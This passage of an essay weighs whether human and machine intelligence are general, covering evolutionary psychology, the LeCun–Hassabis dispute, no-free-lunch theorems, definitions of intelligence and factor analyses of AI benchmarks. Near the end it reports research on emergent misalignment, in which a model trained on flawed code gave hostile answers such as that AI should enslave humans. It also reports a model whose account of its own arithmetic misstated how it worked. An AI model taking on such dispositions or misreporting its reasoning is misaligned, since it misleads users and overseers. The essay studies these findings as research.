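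Chiappe and MacDonald also credit intelligent people with "decontextualisation", the ability to ignore the details of a problem and apply a general rule. In two studies of university students, *g* had a correlation of 0.25 to 0.40 with performance on reasoning problems that often required this ability. But Chiappe and MacDonald also quote Jensen's remark that children learn to decontextualise at school.

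In 2025 Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and their colleagues published a study of 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Nearly all could do complicated sums when selling things, but they did badly on sums that were no harder when these were in the abstract form used at school. Schoolchildren who had never worked in a market showed the opposite pattern. If both groups had learned arithmetic as a general skill, the form of the question should have mattered much less.

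### Old faculties in new uses

Pinker agrees with Cosmides and Tooby that human minds contain many specialised faculties. In his account, people survive by working out within a lifetime how to defeat the defences of plants and other animals, while those defences take many generations to change. Wallace's puzzle is why the same faculties would be useful for science or law.

Pinker thinks humans used metaphor to master subjects they did not evolve for. English speakers use the same verb to say that a messenger went to Istanbul, an inheritance went to Fred and a light went from green to red. The logic carries over along with the words. If a messenger has gone from Paris to Istanbul, he is now in Istanbul and was not there before. Likewise, if Michael has given a book to Lisa, she owns it now and did not before. People can therefore use a faculty that evolved for places and movements to reason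 about ownership, time or the value of a variable. Because they can also combine these ideas freely, they can apply a few old faculties to very many new subjects.

Such phrases could be dead metaphors that speakers memorise without thinking about space. Pinker's best reply is that children invent new ones. One child asked, "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?", meaning after dinner. Experiments have also found that simple spatial reasoning interferes with thoughts about time and possession. This is good evidence that space, time and possession are connected in people's minds, but not that the connection made modern science possible.

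On this view, Ella began with an exact grasp of "one" and "two" and a rough sense of larger amounts. She came to understand larger numbers by noticing the similarity between a growing quantity, a position along a line and the order of the counting words.

Pinker points out that abstract subjects don't come easily to people. For example, untrained people tend to think that a moving object contains a force that keeps it going, as medieval scholars did, and it takes them effort to learn Newton's laws. We would expect a mind that used inborn ideas about pushing and pulling to struggle in this way. But a general learner might make the same mistake, because in daily life a cart stops when nobody pushes it.

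Pinker's explanation needs something that can match any subject with any other, so it overlaps with Chiappe and MacDonald's. He disagrees with them mainly about how much of the human ability to master new subjects comes from the matching and how much comes from the faculties.

### Knowledge that nobody could work out alone

*What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) begins with nearly the same achievements as Yudkowsky and Soares, exploring the ocean depths and crossing the world by air, but gives much of the credit to culture. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) argues that no individual is clever enough to work out how to survive in even one of the places where people live.

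Their best-known case is the British expedition that Sir John Franklin led to the Canadian Arctic in 1845. It was well equipped and had food for three years, but ice trapped its two ships at King William Island. The crew eventually abandoned the ships, and everyone died. The Netsilik Inuit had lived on the island for almost a thousand years, and their name for its main harbour means "lots of fat". They knew how to find seals' breathing holes under the snow and how to sew waterproof boots with needles that made holes narrower than the thread. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903, learned these skills from the Netsilik, and survived. *The Changing Landscape of Arctic Traditional Food* (Lougheed, 2010) reports that he later attributed his success in reaching the South Pole to what the Inuit had taught him.

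Franklin's expedition was an imperfect test of unaided intelligence. *Cannibalism*, a medical review, notes that researchers have proposed lead poisoning, botulism and scurvy as explanations for the men's fate. The expedition also had more than a hundred men, who needed much more food than a small Netsilik camp did.

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland provide better evidence, because they already knew how to live in the Arctic. An epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fishing spears. The survivors remembered these tools but couldn't recreate them, and their numbers fell. Around 1862, migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population grew. Tasmania may be a similar case. Henrich argues in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that its societies lost a series of valuable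 skills over about 8,000 years.

Culture can even preserve a method that individual reasoning would discard. Clarke and Heyes summarize Henrich's view as "Culture is smarter than we are". Bitter manioc, for example, is a root crop containing cyanide, which people remove by long soaking and toasting. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* explains that harmful amounts can remain even after the root stops tasting of poison. A clever cook who skipped the last steps to save work would notice nothing wrong for a long time.

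Ella is in much the same position as the cook. She didn't invent numerals, zero or the idea that a digit's value depends on its column, and carrying works whether or not she understands why. Without such inventions, people may develop little exact arithmetic. In 2004 Pierre Pica and his colleagues reported that speakers of Mundurukú, an Amazonian language with number words only up to about five, could compare and add large quantities approximately. They had trouble with exact sums involving numbers above four or five.

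The cultural explanation is incomplete without an account of where the knowledge came from. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) argues that Henrich does little to demystify the phrase "cultural evolution". *The human life history* partly answers this by proposing that many people of modest intelligence, each choosing and slightly improving what others do, can over generations produce something no genius could have invented. But that requires people who can recognise an improvement and sometimes make one. Boyd and his colleagues accept that humans are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and at reasoning about causes, but deny that this is enough to explain human success.

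### One sum, four explanations

The sharpest conflict is between Pinker and the cultural theorists. Pinker sees no need to give cultural evolution a primary role, beyond what people ordinarily call history. The Polar Inuit are evidence against this view, because they had every reason to reinvent the kayak but didn't do so in about 40 years. Arithmetic is also evidence against it, since no child works out column addition alone. But Pinker's account of how Ella comes to understand numbers could be correct even if he underrates the people who invented the numerals.

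Hunting can combine knowledge from earlier generations with improvisation. Pinker quotes an anthropologist's description of Yanomamö men in the Amazon smoking an armadillo out of its burrow with material from old termite nests. After they had dug several holes without success, one man knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it, while the others listened at the surface for the knot. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo. Pinker thinks the hunters inherited some of these methods and improvised others on the spot.

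Cosmides and Tooby are closer to Chiappe and MacDonald than their arguments suggest. Cosmides and Tooby allow that some general mechanisms can work well when specialised ones guide them, and Chiappe and MacDonald allow that general mechanisms draw on specialised ones. They mainly disagree about which kind of mechanism contributes more. Ella's case can't settle that, because she apparently needs a number sense, a way of connecting it with lines and words, enough working memory to carry a digit, and a teacher. If she lacked any one of these, she would have trouble adding 47 and 38, at least while she is learning.

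### What the argument from novelty proves

So the argument is right that some capacity must extend well beyond the problems our ancestors faced. But content-independence also requires that this capacity work without any knowledge of its subject, and none of the four explanations supports that. Chiappe and MacDonald come closest, but even they think that inborn motives must guide the general mechanisms and that analogies start from something familiar.

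Even apart from the knowledge they use, the general mechanisms may have some content built in. Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, objects that Chiappe and MacDonald can't explain general intelligence as an adaptation to novelty, because natural selection needs conditions that recur. In his view, some relations recur even in new problems. Causes produce effects, things that are alike in some ways tend to be alike in others, and some events reliably occur together. These relations have held in nearly every problem that any animal has faced, so evolution could have built them into the way people learn.

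If he is right, people could master rockets because they could already reason about cause and effect. That ability would then be extremely broad, because it assumes that causes have regular effects, which is true almost everywhere. A mind that relied on it would still do badly in a world where that assumption was false.

The argument from novelty also doesn't settle whether intelligence is uniform. Ella's correct answer could have come from one process or several, as with Fodor's two adding machines.

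## Whether any intelligence can be fully general

The broadest human abilities seem to rest on assumptions, such as that causes have regular effects. Mathematicians can prove that a mind with no such assumptions could not learn anything from experience. This proof was part of a public argument in December 2025 between two prominent AI researchers about whether general intelligence exists.

### LeCun and Hassabis

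Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they can't remember enough possible continuations to search through them.

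Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from. But he called brains "extremely general", because in theory such a system can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also gave a short version of the argument from novelty. People's chess playing impressed him less than the fact that they invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

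LeCun and Hassabis disagreed about how to describe the human mind, not about how good present AI models are. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a May 2025 interview in which LeCun said that nobody would reach human-level AI just by scaling up large language models. Fortune (2026) reports that in January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Hassabis also described current systems as "nowhere near" human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI).

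LeCun and three co-authors argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., February 2026) that human intelligence "is not general in any meaningful way" and that AI researchers should stop aiming for generality.

### Is Magnus Carlsen good at chess?

Goldfeder and colleagues think people mean two things when they call human intelligence general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many kinds of task, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly. The researchers reply that the same adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The other meaning is that people can specialise in anything, whether medicine, plumbing or chess.

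Goldfeder and colleagues reply to this second idea with the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player ever. Carlsen shows how far a human can adapt to chess, yet it is now quite easy to write a program that plays much better. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans in general are bad at it.

Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), treats level and generality as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were barely articulate but general. The program that beats Carlsen is like the calculator. Carlsen may be mediocre compared with the best possible chess player, but that has little to do with how many things people can do, and a mind that was mediocre at everything would still be general.

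The paper also relies on Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Walking and other tasks that people find easy are much harder for computers than chess, which people find hard. Goldfeder and colleagues explain that evolution equipped people for what they needed to survive, which included walking but not chess. In Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, LeCun says that no robot can yet do what a cat can do.

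The paradox suggests that people have specialised equipment for movement and perception, and that they misjudge how much work it does, as Cosmides and Tooby argued about instinct blindness. But it also shows that people can do some things without equipment made for the purpose. They can play chess, even if badly, while a bat, which is far more specialised, doesn't play at all.

### Three days at the bakery

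LeCun's side also relies on the "no free lunch" theorems. In 1996, David Wolpert proved, roughly, that if every possible pattern is equally likely, no learning method does better on average than any other on cases it has not yet seen. He and William Macready published a version for search problems in 1997.

Suppose a village bakery doesn't post its opening hours. Nadia visits on Monday and Tuesday and wants to guess whether it will be open on Wednesday. If 1 means open and 0 means closed, there are eight possible patterns for the three days: 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. If the bakery was open on both days, only 110 and 111 are still possible. Either guess about Wednesday is right for one of these and wrong for the other. The same is true whatever she saw on the first two days, so if all eight patterns are equally likely, every rule for guessing is right half the time.

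Now suppose that the bakery tends to stay open or stay shut. The two constant patterns, 111 and 000, have a probability of 1/4 each, and the other six have 1/12 each. After two open days, 111 is three times as likely as 110, so the probability that the bakery will be open on Wednesday is

(1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4.

In another village, the baker might prefer to alternate, so that 101 and 010 each have a probability of 1/4 and the other six sequences each have a probability of 1/12. The table shows how often three simple rules would be right.

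| Nadia's guess for Wednesday | All patterns equally likely | Constant patterns likelier | Alternating patterns likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as Tuesday | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Opposite of Tuesday | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Always open | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each rule has an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that lets a learner prefer one generalisation to another that fits the same data. "Same as Tuesday" assumes that things stay as they are, which makes predictions better in one village and worse in the next. Without any bias, Nadia would have no reason to prefer 111 to 110, however long she had watched the bakery.

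This refutes the strictest form of content-independence, because a process that assumed nothing about any subject could not learn from experience. But the assumptions may be extremely broad. "Things tend to stay as they are" is useful for predicting bakeries, mountains and people's tempers, so the theorems don't establish Cosmides and Tooby's view that a mind needs separate assumptions for each subject.

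The theorems also have little bearing on the real world, because they assume that every pattern is equally likely. With all eight patterns equally likely, the baker might as well toss a coin every morning, and Monday and Tuesday are no guide to Wednesday. No learner beats any other in such a world because nobody can learn anything. The assumption becomes less realistic as days are added. Over 100 days, fewer than one in a thousand of the possible patterns could be produced by a computer program at least 11 binary digits shorter than a plain list of the days. Almost all the patterns are therefore as disorderly as coin tosses, whereas real bakeries keep regular hours.

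Hassabis had already accepted that any finite system needs some specialisation. Goldfeder and colleagues go further and use the theorem to argue that no AI could do everything computable. They add that a system with finite energy would have to divide it among infinitely many tasks, leaving almost none for each. But tasks can share a method. A child who has learned long division can divide any of infinitely many pairs of numbers without having studied each pair separately.

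### A score for every possible environment

In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, and Marcus Hutter published a definition of universal intelligence. They imagine an agent that acts in an environment and receives observations and rewards in return. In chess, for example, the environment includes the board, the rules and the opponent, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. The agent's intelligence is a weighted total of how well it does in every computable environment, meaning every environment that a computer program could simulate:

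Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and Σ means adding up the results for all computable environments. V(π, μ) is the agent's total reward in that environment, averaged over the effects of chance, and is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about 1/1,000,000.

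The weights keep the total finite. They also favour simple explanations, much as the rule "Same as Tuesday" favours constant patterns, so the no-free-lunch theorems don't apply to the measure and some agents score higher than others. Legg and Hutter's formula is a model of ideal general intelligence, something Pinker complains no logician has ever set out. Hutter had already described an ideal agent that would get the highest possible score, though it would need unlimited computing power.

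Goldfeder and colleagues object that no agent with finite resources could do well in so many environments. No such agent could get a perfect score, but Legg and Hutter's measure is a scale, which can be useful even if nothing reaches the top.

The bigger problem is that nobody can calculate the score. Adding up infinitely many environments is hard, and there is also no general way to calculate K, the length of an environment's shortest program. Suppose a program could calculate K for any environment. A slightly longer program could then go through all the environments in order, stop at the first one whose K is more than a million bits, and simulate it. But this longer program would itself be a program for that environment, and it could be much shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Researchers can often find a short program for an environment, but they can't generally prove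 that no shorter one exists.

K also depends on the programming language. If a language has a single command for setting up a game of chess, chess counts as very simple. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a sufficiently odd choice of language could make the scores almost arbitrary. So even a measure of success in every possible environment has an inductive bias, which comes from the language.

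### Measuring how fast a mind learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His definition takes into account what the system already knew, how much practice it had, and how much the new tasks differ from those it practised.

Suppose Omar and Priya become equally good at a card game, Omar after 20 hands and Priya after 2,000. By Chollet's definition, Omar has shown more intelligence, unless he already knew a similar game. A strong chess program may have shown very little, because its developers can produce its skill with built-in knowledge or millions of practice games. Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't adjust for prior knowledge or practice, so an agent with the answers built in earns the same rewards as one that works them out equally fast.

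Chollet also published a set of puzzles, ARC, to measure this efficiency. He designed them to require only the kind of core knowledge that Spelke attributes to babies, so that people and machines would start from roughly the same place. The AI researcher Joscha Bach similarly tells Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to train on the whole internet.

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of this kind by whether they measure what a system can do or what it can learn to do, and by how wide a range of tasks they cover. They reject the first five definitions in the table and then offer their own.

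| Definition | Doing or learning | Range of tasks | Their main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Doing | Every computable environment | Impossible with finite resources |
| Chollet | Learning | A chosen range, with human abilities as the reference | Not really general |
| Hassabis | Doing | Nearly all human cognitive tasks | Not really general; omits physical tasks |
| Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | Doing | What a well-educated adult can do | Not really general; too narrow |
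| OpenAI's charter | Doing | Most economically valuable work | No way to test an ever-growing list of tasks |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | Learning | Everything people can do, plus other useful tasks | |

Something can be called general and still have limits. A general hospital, for example, doesn't treat animals. The objection that a definition is "not really general" assumes that "general" must mean "without limits". Chollet says that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, which Goldfeder and colleagues call a contradiction in terms.

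Their own target, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is a system that can adapt to outdo people at any task people can do, and to perform useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. This is a broad goal for a paper that argues for specialisation, and it demands more than several of the definitions they reject. They leave open what makes a task useful.

Measuring learning speed also requires a list of tasks, because a tester has to choose what the system should learn. A tennis player will learn squash quickly and Chinese slowly, so her average speed depends on the list. It also depends on what she already knows, which Chollet's definition takes into account, unlike a measure of speed alone.

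Goldfeder and colleagues recommend building specialized systems, with the slogan that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry. Their best example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and owes much of its success to a design and training specific to that task. Training a system on several tasks at once can help if the tasks share a structure, but it can also make the system worse at each of them, which researchers call negative transfer.

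The slogan fits with their broad goal if one way of learning can produce many separate specialists, as it may do in human experts.

### What a universal computer can't learn

Hassabis's main argument is that brains are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936, is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed list of rules. With suitable rules, it can do any calculation a known computer can do. A system that can simulate every Turing machine is called Turing-complete.

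Very simple things can be Turing-complete. One example is a row of black and white squares in which each square's colour at the next step depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. In 2004 Matthew Cook published a proof that one rule of this kind can carry out any computation, given the right starting row. Nobody would call the row of squares intelligent. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay defending the idea of general intelligence, also grants that it doesn't take much to make a system Turing-complete.

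Hassabis makes the stronger claim that such a system can *learn* anything computable. Taken literally, that is false, even with unlimited time, memory and data. Suppose Nadia's baker knows how she makes her predictions and each day does the opposite of what she predicts. If she follows a fixed method that a computer could carry out, the baker's behaviour is computable too, since he only has to run her method and reverse the answer. Yet she will always be wrong. Her neighbour could predict the baker perfectly by doing the same calculation, but a different baker could outwit the neighbour. So no computable method of prediction can learn every computable pattern. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963.

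Unlike the no-free-lunch theorems, this result doesn't depend on treating all patterns as equally likely. But people seldom run into this limit, because the weather and the stars don't do the opposite of whatever people expect. Hassabis may have meant only that a person could eventually learn to follow any program someone explained to her. That claim is more plausible, but someone would first have to find the program.

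Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are even approximately Turing-complete, but they think the question matters little because real people have limited time, memory and attention. Chess shows how severe these limits are. Suppose a program examines a million positions a second. A person checking one position a minute, without sleeping, would need almost two years to match one second of the program's work. She could do the calculation in principle, but this would not help her win a game. Carlsen, however, relies on recognising patterns he has learned rather than checking a million positions, so comparing raw computing speed leaves out most of what makes him good.

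### Blind spots

Goldfeder and colleagues write, "We feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots ..." They point out that there are unimaginably many possible functions (rules that assign an output to every input) and that people can represent only a tiny fraction of them.

A grid of nine squares, each black or white, can form 512 different pictures. There are 2^512 ways to sort these pictures into two groups, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Some sortings follow a rule that a person could discover, such as "more black than white". The overwhelming majority follow no rule much shorter than a complete list of each picture's group. For a grid of 100 squares, that list would have about 10^30 entries, too many for any existing computer to store. People can't learn such sortings, but neither can any computer, and the sortings have no simpler rule to understand.

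Other blind spots concern problems that do have a pattern. LeCun told his audience in India that people are terrible at chess, planning routes and solving equations, and the paper adds that many animals locate objects by echoes far better than people can. These examples are better evidence that human abilities are uneven, but people can still perceive these blind spots. They discovered how bats use echoes and wrote the programs that plan routes. People can evidently understand a problem well enough to build a machine for it even when they can't solve it quickly themselves.

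LeCun could answer that people notice only the limits close to what they can already do. "We think we're general because we can only imagine problems we ourselves can understand", he said in India. This may be true but is hard to test, because any example he gave would be a problem that somebody had imagined. As with instinct blindness, being unaware of a limit is no evidence that the limit exists. The argument does show that we can't conclude human intelligence is universal just because people rarely meet a problem they can't think about at all.

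### How much of the dispute is about words

LeCun and Hassabis agree on most of the facts. Neither thinks that people can solve every computable problem or that Carlsen plays perfect chess, and both accept that people can learn a remarkable range of things. Hassabis calls this range "general", while Goldfeder and colleagues prefer to call it specialised adaptation. In terms of the five meanings of "general", Hassabis means roughly that people can learn many things, and LeCun denies that they can solve everything, so both can be right.

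Hassabis is closer to ordinary usage. We call human intelligence general without requiring anyone to solve every computable problem. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes researchers who apply the same standard to machines and argue that we credit people with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence" than language models already provide. By September 2026, when OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived or soon would, the term had become even less precise. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complained to Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superhuman intelligence, or even consciousness.

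Goldfeder and colleagues expect the objection that they are only arguing about a word. They reply that words matter a great deal when they name a field's goal, because researchers who believe people are fully general may aim only to copy people. This is a reasonable worry about choosing goals, but it doesn't show that the word is wrong. Ben Goertzel, one of the first researchers to promote AGI, uses the term freely and still calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

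Both sides even value something like adaptability, which LeCun calls "the hallmark of true intelligence". Later in 2026 Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead DeepMind's Gemini models, said that seven years earlier he would probably have called such models AGI, but that they still could not learn from experience, according to The Decoder.

People still disagree about whether the best AI will be one broad system or a collection of specialists. The answer depends on how much the tasks people care about have in common. If folding proteins and folding laundry share almost nothing, a system that does both will waste some of its capacity. But if both benefit from the same knowledge of how objects bend and stick together, learning one might help with the other. The no-free-lunch theorems can't settle the question, because they are about all possible tasks, and only a few of those are likely to matter to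 anyone.

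## What AI models show about general and specialised ability

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers can copy a model, train each copy on a different subject and then examine what changed inside it, which they can't do with a child. They can also give hundreds of models the same exams. Language models learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so studying them can't settle how the human mind works. But it can show whether some of the spotlight picture's four claims can be true while others are false.

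### One factor in the exam results

AI researchers usually test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics, programming and following instructions. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, well above the 40% or 50% usual for *g* in people. Every benchmark loaded highly on this factor, from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a science test.

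Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found an even stronger pattern in fewer models. He collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the possible scores were missing. Only 19 models had scores on all five benchmarks in his main analysis. Among those 19, the first principal component (the weighted total of scores that captures the most variance) accounted for 90% of it.

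Random positive correlations among five imaginary tests produced a factor that explained only 47% of the variance on average, so 75% and 90% are impressive. They are good evidence for a single strength, at least for AI models taking exams.

In Krakauer's data, the correlation between HumanEval, a test of writing short computer programs, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, is only 0.04. Krakauer takes this to suggest that the two abilities are nearly independent, but it could also result from which models took both tests. MMLU-Pro is fairly new, so mostly later models have scores on it, and many of those do so well on HumanEval that it barely distinguishes them. The sample was also small, with only nine models scored on all six tests he compared. In the larger study by Haznitrama and colleagues, a newer programming test had a loading of 0.93 and MMLU-Pro had 0.83. If one factor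 explains both, their correlation should be about 0.93 × 0.83, or 0.77, so I would not put much weight on the 0.04.

The "fall" in Krakauer's title is a drop from 92% for seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% for seven released in the following six months. Krakauer thinks AI companies had all been taking the same approach, training bigger models on more text, and then began to specialise. On a set of four benchmarks, the figure for the next period was 64%, but it comes from only four models.

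Companies may well have specialised, but the pattern could also arise if later models were closer together in overall level. Their individual quirks would then account for more of the remaining differences. Similarly, when adults race against ten-year-olds, the result of one race predicts the next very well, but an Olympic final predicts much less because the runners are so evenly matched that small things decide the order. Krakauer's own significance tests do not confirm a second factor in any period.

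Krakauer also removed the general component from the scores and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative. He concludes that abilities trade off against each other, so that a gain in one comes with a loss in another. But much of this pattern follows from the arithmetic of removing the component. His five benchmarks have almost equal weight in it, so removing it is close to subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, and a model that is above its average on one test has to be below it on others. With five tests that vary about equally, the average correlation has to be around −1/4 whatever the models are like, and Krakauer's was −0.24.

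Competition mathematics still correlates with hard science (0.59), and school arithmetic still correlates with programming (0.53). Krakauer calls the first pair reasoning and the second execution. The pairs could also simply differ in difficulty, since models came close to full marks on the second while still doing poorly on the first.

### Analyses that find several factors

Other researchers have found more than one factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by Kearns (2025), describes three earlier analyses. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors among 29 models, which they named language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a general factor and one narrower factor, for reading, writing and knowledge of particular subjects. The same year Yangjun Ruan and colleagues summarised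 the scores of 77 models with three components, the first of which accounted for most of the variation.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Factors or components kept | Share of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | About 30 | 3 | 33% of shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 2 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | 3 | About 80% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | 72% of shared variance |
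| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 | 90% |

The percentages are not all comparable, because two of them leave out whatever is specific to a single test. The number of factors also depends on which tests are used, so someone who includes five kinds of reading exercise is likely to find a reading factor.

Finding three factors doesn't rule out a general one, because the factors may correlate with each other. Burnell's comprehension factor correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning. Thurstone's primary abilities were also correlated, and psychologists responded by adding a general factor, *g*, above them.

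Treating models like people in a survey is also a problem because many are slightly altered copies of one another. Ilić and Gignac cut their list from 3,862 models to 591 for this reason. Companies can also train for the benchmarks they know matter. A company that works hard on all the famous tests will produce a model that does well on all of them, and this alone would strengthen the correlations.

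### Bigger models do better at nearly everything

The main objection to an AI version of *g* is that it may measure model size. If children aged five to fifteen all take the same tests, their vocabulary scores will correlate strongly with their long division scores, and both will correlate with shoe size, because older children generally do better on tests and have bigger feet. Spearman adjusted his school results for age to avoid this problem. Models vary even more than children do, and some have a thousand times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) as others.

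Kearns tested the objection on thousands of freely available models, using 19 tasks that ranged from working out logical formulas to detecting sarcasm. Model size accounted for 12% to 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task, and about 47% of the variation in the largest factor. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 when Kearns removed the effect of size. Size therefore explains a good part of the pattern, but scores on different tasks still correlate fairly strongly among models of the same size.

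Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. In his preferred analysis, which includes size, the factor splits into factors with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. But that analysis also rescales the scores, because accuracy rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as models grow. When he rescaled the scores but left size out, the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the split came from the rescaling and had little to do with size.

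Newer models also tend to be better at everything, so Krakauer checked whether this explained the correlations. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance on each of his five benchmarks. After he removed the trend over time, every correlation was still positive and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance.

Neither check removes every common cause. Two models of the same size and age can differ in the amount and quality of their training text, and better text probably helps with most subjects.

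It is also unclear how damaging the objection is. If one quantity improves performance on nearly every subject, single strength is partly true, even if that quantity is just size. But this doesn't support uniformity, because size may improve many separate mechanisms at once, like the voltage shared by the workshop's separate machines.

### Training on one subject and testing on another

Training experiments can show whether learning one subject helps with another, which correlations can't. In 2024 Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at the AI company Cohere trained some models on ordinary text and others on a mixture of text and computer code. Adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8% and programming about twelvefold. The gain in reasoning is far transfer of a kind that brain-training experiments on people have mostly failed to find, although the models improved most in the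 subject they had studied.

The method of training also affects whether a model's gains in one subject carry over to others. In supervised fine-tuning, a model already trained on general text learns to imitate worked solutions word by word. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions and receives a reward when the answer is right. In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 models that other groups had trained to reason, and found that most of those that were good at mathematics had improved little in other subjects. They then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone. The copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other subjects, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning often got worse at them.

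Their explanation is that imitation shifts a model toward someone else's way of writing and disturbs abilities unrelated to mathematics, while reinforcement starts from what the model already does and changes less of it. A habit such as checking an answer before giving it could then carry over from algebra to chemistry. This is close to the modest form of redirection, in which a student keeps her way of working but still has to learn the new subject. Experiments on people have rarely been able to test that form.

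But the gains from reinforcement don't carry over to every subject. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues, also in 2025, used it to train models in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and reading tables. The models improved easily in mathematics, programming and science when trained in another subject, but they needed direct training to improve in the other three. Those first three subjects appear most often in models' original training text, so practice in one may work partly by reviving knowledge of another. If so, how well a model can redirect its ability to a subject depends on what it already knows about that subject.

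### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In a 2025 study, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The examples dealt only with programming, but on a selected set of ordinary questions the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave such answers to the same questions.

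The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples explained that they needed the flawed code for a computer security class. The model had apparently learned something like a character, one that would secretly give bad code to a person who trusted it. A learned way of programming can't alone explain the effect, because the code was the same in both cases.

OpenAI researchers later found a pattern of internal activity in a model with this problem, which they linked to morally dubious characters in the text it was first trained on. Strengthening the pattern made the model's answers worse, and weakening it made them better. Training the model on a few hundred harmless examples undid most of the damage.

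These results show that narrow training can affect something that a model uses on every subject. They are weaker evidence for redirection, which concerns ability. A change in disposition can spread without any skill being transferred, as when a man who becomes bitter at work is also unpleasant at home.

### Shared and specialised parts inside a model

Researchers have found that some parts of AI models serve one kind of material and others serve many. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues used Fedorenko's comparison between sentences and made-up words to identify the language units in 18 models. Switching off a small share of these units badly damaged the models' handling of language, but switching off the same number of randomly chosen units had little effect. The team also looked for units specialised for reasoning or for thinking about other people, and found clear ones in only some models.

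This looks like a human brain injury, but the men with severe aphasia who could still do arithmetic could see the numbers on the page. A language model receives its sums as text, so damage to its language units may stop it from processing the question correctly. That makes it hard to show that a model can still reason after its language units are damaged.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traced how one Claude model finds the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the processing used the same internal features in all three languages, including one for smallness and one for opposites. Other features then produced the answer in the right language. A model with a separate store of knowledge for each language would not share features in this way.

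They also traced how it adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the answer, while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the units and carrying the 1, as Ella does. It had learned from people how to explain a sum, but had picked up a different way of doing one. This illustrates Cosmides and Tooby's point that a system's own account may reveal little about its mechanisms.

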